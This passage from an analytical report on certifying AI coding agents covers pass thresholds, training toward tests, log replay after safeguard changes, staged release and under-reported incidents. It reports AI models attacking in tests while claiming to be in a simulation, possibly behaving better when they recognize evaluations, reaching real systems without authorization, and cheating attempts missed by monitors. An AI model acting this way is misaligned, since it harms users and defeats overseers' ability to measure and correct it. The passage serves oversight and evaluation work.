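Järviniemi and colleagues give two reasons to distrust that argument. The model's justifications for believing it was in a simulation were invalid, and it often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such conduct as important evidence of a failure, regardless of the model's reasoning about simulations. The equivalent rule for a pass threshold is to count such conduct as a violation.

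Newer models behaved better in these tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Either would lower the observed rate of misbehavior, but only better training would make the agent safer in deployment.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low. METR based this view mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. It found the report "far from adequate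 for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Because METR's conclusion depends on limited capabilities, it has to be reassessed for each more capable model, even if the new model's test scores are just as good.

### When the threshold becomes a training target

Developers can train towards a published threshold. Suppose that in every public test episode, colleagues' files are in a folder called "shared". A developer who trains the coding agent on similar episodes may teach it to leave folders with that name alone, while it still deletes a colleague's notes from a folder called "misc". The agent's score then rises much faster than its safety, even if the developer didn't intend to cheat.

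*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports this effect in older Claude models. Anthropic tried several ways to reduce the models' misbehavior on a test built around fictional dilemmas. Training on cases like those in the test improved the score on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, which looked quite different from the test, cut its own misbehavior on the test to about zero. So a developer can reasonably train for the property itself, and the laboratory should check whether the training also improved behavior outside the test.

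Comparing results on public and hidden episodes can show whether an improvement extends to new cases. In Anthropic's work on auto mode, Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, shared a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened its classifier against them. Apollo then retested with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version caught. This is good evidence that the improvement extended to new attacks, although Apollo's two sets may still resemble each other more than they resemble attacks from other sources.

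A hidden test slowly becomes public if developers can take it often enough. They learn something about its contents from each result, particularly when the laboratory returns the failed episodes for repair. The laboratory should retire any episodes it returns.

### When an update voids a pass

A certificate has to name the exact system tested, because agents change quickly. Trajectory Labs recorded which versions of Claude Code and Codex it tested in July. By the time Anthropic published the results on August 7, OpenAI had released a new version of the Codex safeguard, which Anthropic noted could change the outcome.

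Retesting from scratch after every change would be expensive. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, work out how much a company can learn from the logs it already has. Suppose the company wants its blocking program to intervene sooner. It can apply the new rule to each logged episode and find the first action at which the old and new rules differ:

- If they never differ, the episode would have ended as it did.
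- If the new rule stops the episode, the log shows everything up to that point, and the company only has to decide how to count an unfinished task.
- If the new rule refuses the action and lets the agent try again, the log can't show what the agent would have done next. The company has to restore a saved copy of the environment from that moment and run the rest.

The log must record when harm occurred. If it records only that an episode included a forbidden deletion, nobody can tell whether the new rule would have stopped the agent in time. In the experiments, leaving out the timing raised the amount of harm the researchers had to allow for by up to 2.5 times.

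| Change to the coding agent | What old logs can settle | What still needs a run |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking program stops episodes sooner | All episodes, if the log gives the time of each harm | Nothing |
| Blocking program refuses and allows a retry | Episodes without a refusal | Episodes with a refusal, from that point on |
| New model | Episodes in which it acts exactly as logged | Most others |
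| New instructions tell the agent about the blocking program | Little, because its behavior may change from the start | A new test |

The third row is less useful than it seems, because a new model will usually void the pass. If the new model picks the same action as the old one 99% of the time, independently at each step, only 13% of 200-action episodes will match to the end.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method with an agent that ran commands in an isolated environment. A log of 7,200 episodes was not enough to decide whether to adopt either of two rules that allowed retries. Rerunning only the blocked episodes led to the same decisions as live tests, with about half as many calls to the agent. The predictions failed when the agent's instructions announced the rule, because the agent could then act differently before the rule applied.

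The method is less useful for rare violations because its estimates are imprecise. The researchers aimed to predict harm rates to within 1.5 percentage points, which is 150 times the coding agent's limit of 0.01%. Small differences between the restored environment and the real one can also matter. If 10% of episodes need a rerun and the restored environment changes the outcome in up to 1% of those, the estimated harm rate could be off by up to 0.1 percentage points, ten times the limit. The company can therefore use the method to show that a change is plainly harmful, but not that it keeps the agent within the limit.

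### What a staged release can confirm

In real use, the agent faces the real mix of situations and has less reason to suspect a test. A company can use this by releasing the agent to a few customers first and expanding only while the results are good. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that testing before release is still necessary, but that control should rest mainly on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorization.

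Suppose the coding agent handles 3% of the company's work for a month, or about 2,500 episodes. If the laboratory overlooked something and the true rate is 1 in 200, the company can expect 12 or 13 violations and will notice at once. If the true rate is 1 in 2,000, five times the limit, the company has a 29% chance of seeing none. The first stage therefore reveals only large errors in the laboratory's result.

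Full use provides stronger evidence within weeks. At a million episodes a year, the agent completes 77,535 episodes in about four weeks. If the company detects every violation and there are three or fewer by then, the statistical evidence would be as strong as a pass on the laboratory test that permits three violations in that many episodes.

A standard can also use the same counts to revoke a pass. An agent at the limit would average 8.3 violations a month and would commit 14 or more in only about 5% of months. The standard could therefore suspend an agent that commits 14 violations in a month until engineers have found the cause. It should also suspend an agent after a single catastrophic violation, since the ceiling allows only one in ten years.

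Early customers bear more of the risk under this scheme. Bishop acknowledged the same drawback when he proposed that aviation safety cases count the repair of software faults after they appear. Standards and regulators did not allow such arguments at the time. The scheme's benefit also depends on how quickly the operator reacts. Bishop expects a fault to cause ten failures if the fleet is grounded, but 21 if a growing fleet keeps flying and each repair attempt takes three months. A company can switch off a coding agent much faster than an airline can ground its aircraft, but it needs the authority and a working procedure to do so. It can also choose early customers who have tested their backups and know that they are first.

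Incidents outside ordinary use can change a safety assessment. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "very low", but raised it to "low" after several cases in which its models reached real systems during cybersecurity tests.

### Violations that nobody reports

Incident counts are reliable only if someone notices the incidents. Suppose the coding agent's true rate rises to three times the limit, or 25 violations a month. If every violation is detected, the company will almost certainly reach its trigger of 14. If customers notice and report only 1 in 5, the company will receive about five reports a month and have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching 14.

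Lowering the trigger helps only partly. If 1 in 5 failures is reported, an agent at the limit would produce five or more reports in about 3% of months, so five is a fair trigger, but an agent at three times the limit would reach it in only 56% of months. Under-reporting also makes a month without reports much less reassuring. Showing compliance with the limit would take about 150,000 episodes without a report, compared with 29,956 episodes known to be free of failures.

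Even developers who search their own records can miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 141,000 test transcripts that found three incidents of unauthorized access to real systems. The scan overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth, from January, which came to light only in August while staff were gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious. AISI similarly treats its monitor's count of cheating attempts as a lower bound, because the monitor may miss some.

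Selection can distort field data too. Anthropic graded real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026, but only those that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. Among these, 2.4% of auto mode sessions and 6.3% of sessions with manual approval involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. These figures are therefore not rates for all sessions, and they would omit any kind of harm that never triggers a flag.

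To correct for under-reporting, the company has to estimate the share of violations that customers report. It can compare the files before and after a random sample of episodes, count every forbidden deletion, and check how many of them customers had reported. If violations occur at the limit of 1 in 10,000, the company has to sample about 500,000 episodes to find 50, so only an automatic comparison is practical. Once that comparison works, the company may as well run it on every episode.

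A rule that revokes certificates after too many incidents also gives companies a reason to look less carefully for them. Outside access to the records can counter this. Seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its risk report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A standard can give an independent reviewer the same kind of access and treat missing logs as a reason to suspend the pass, so that companies gain nothing by failing to record incidents.
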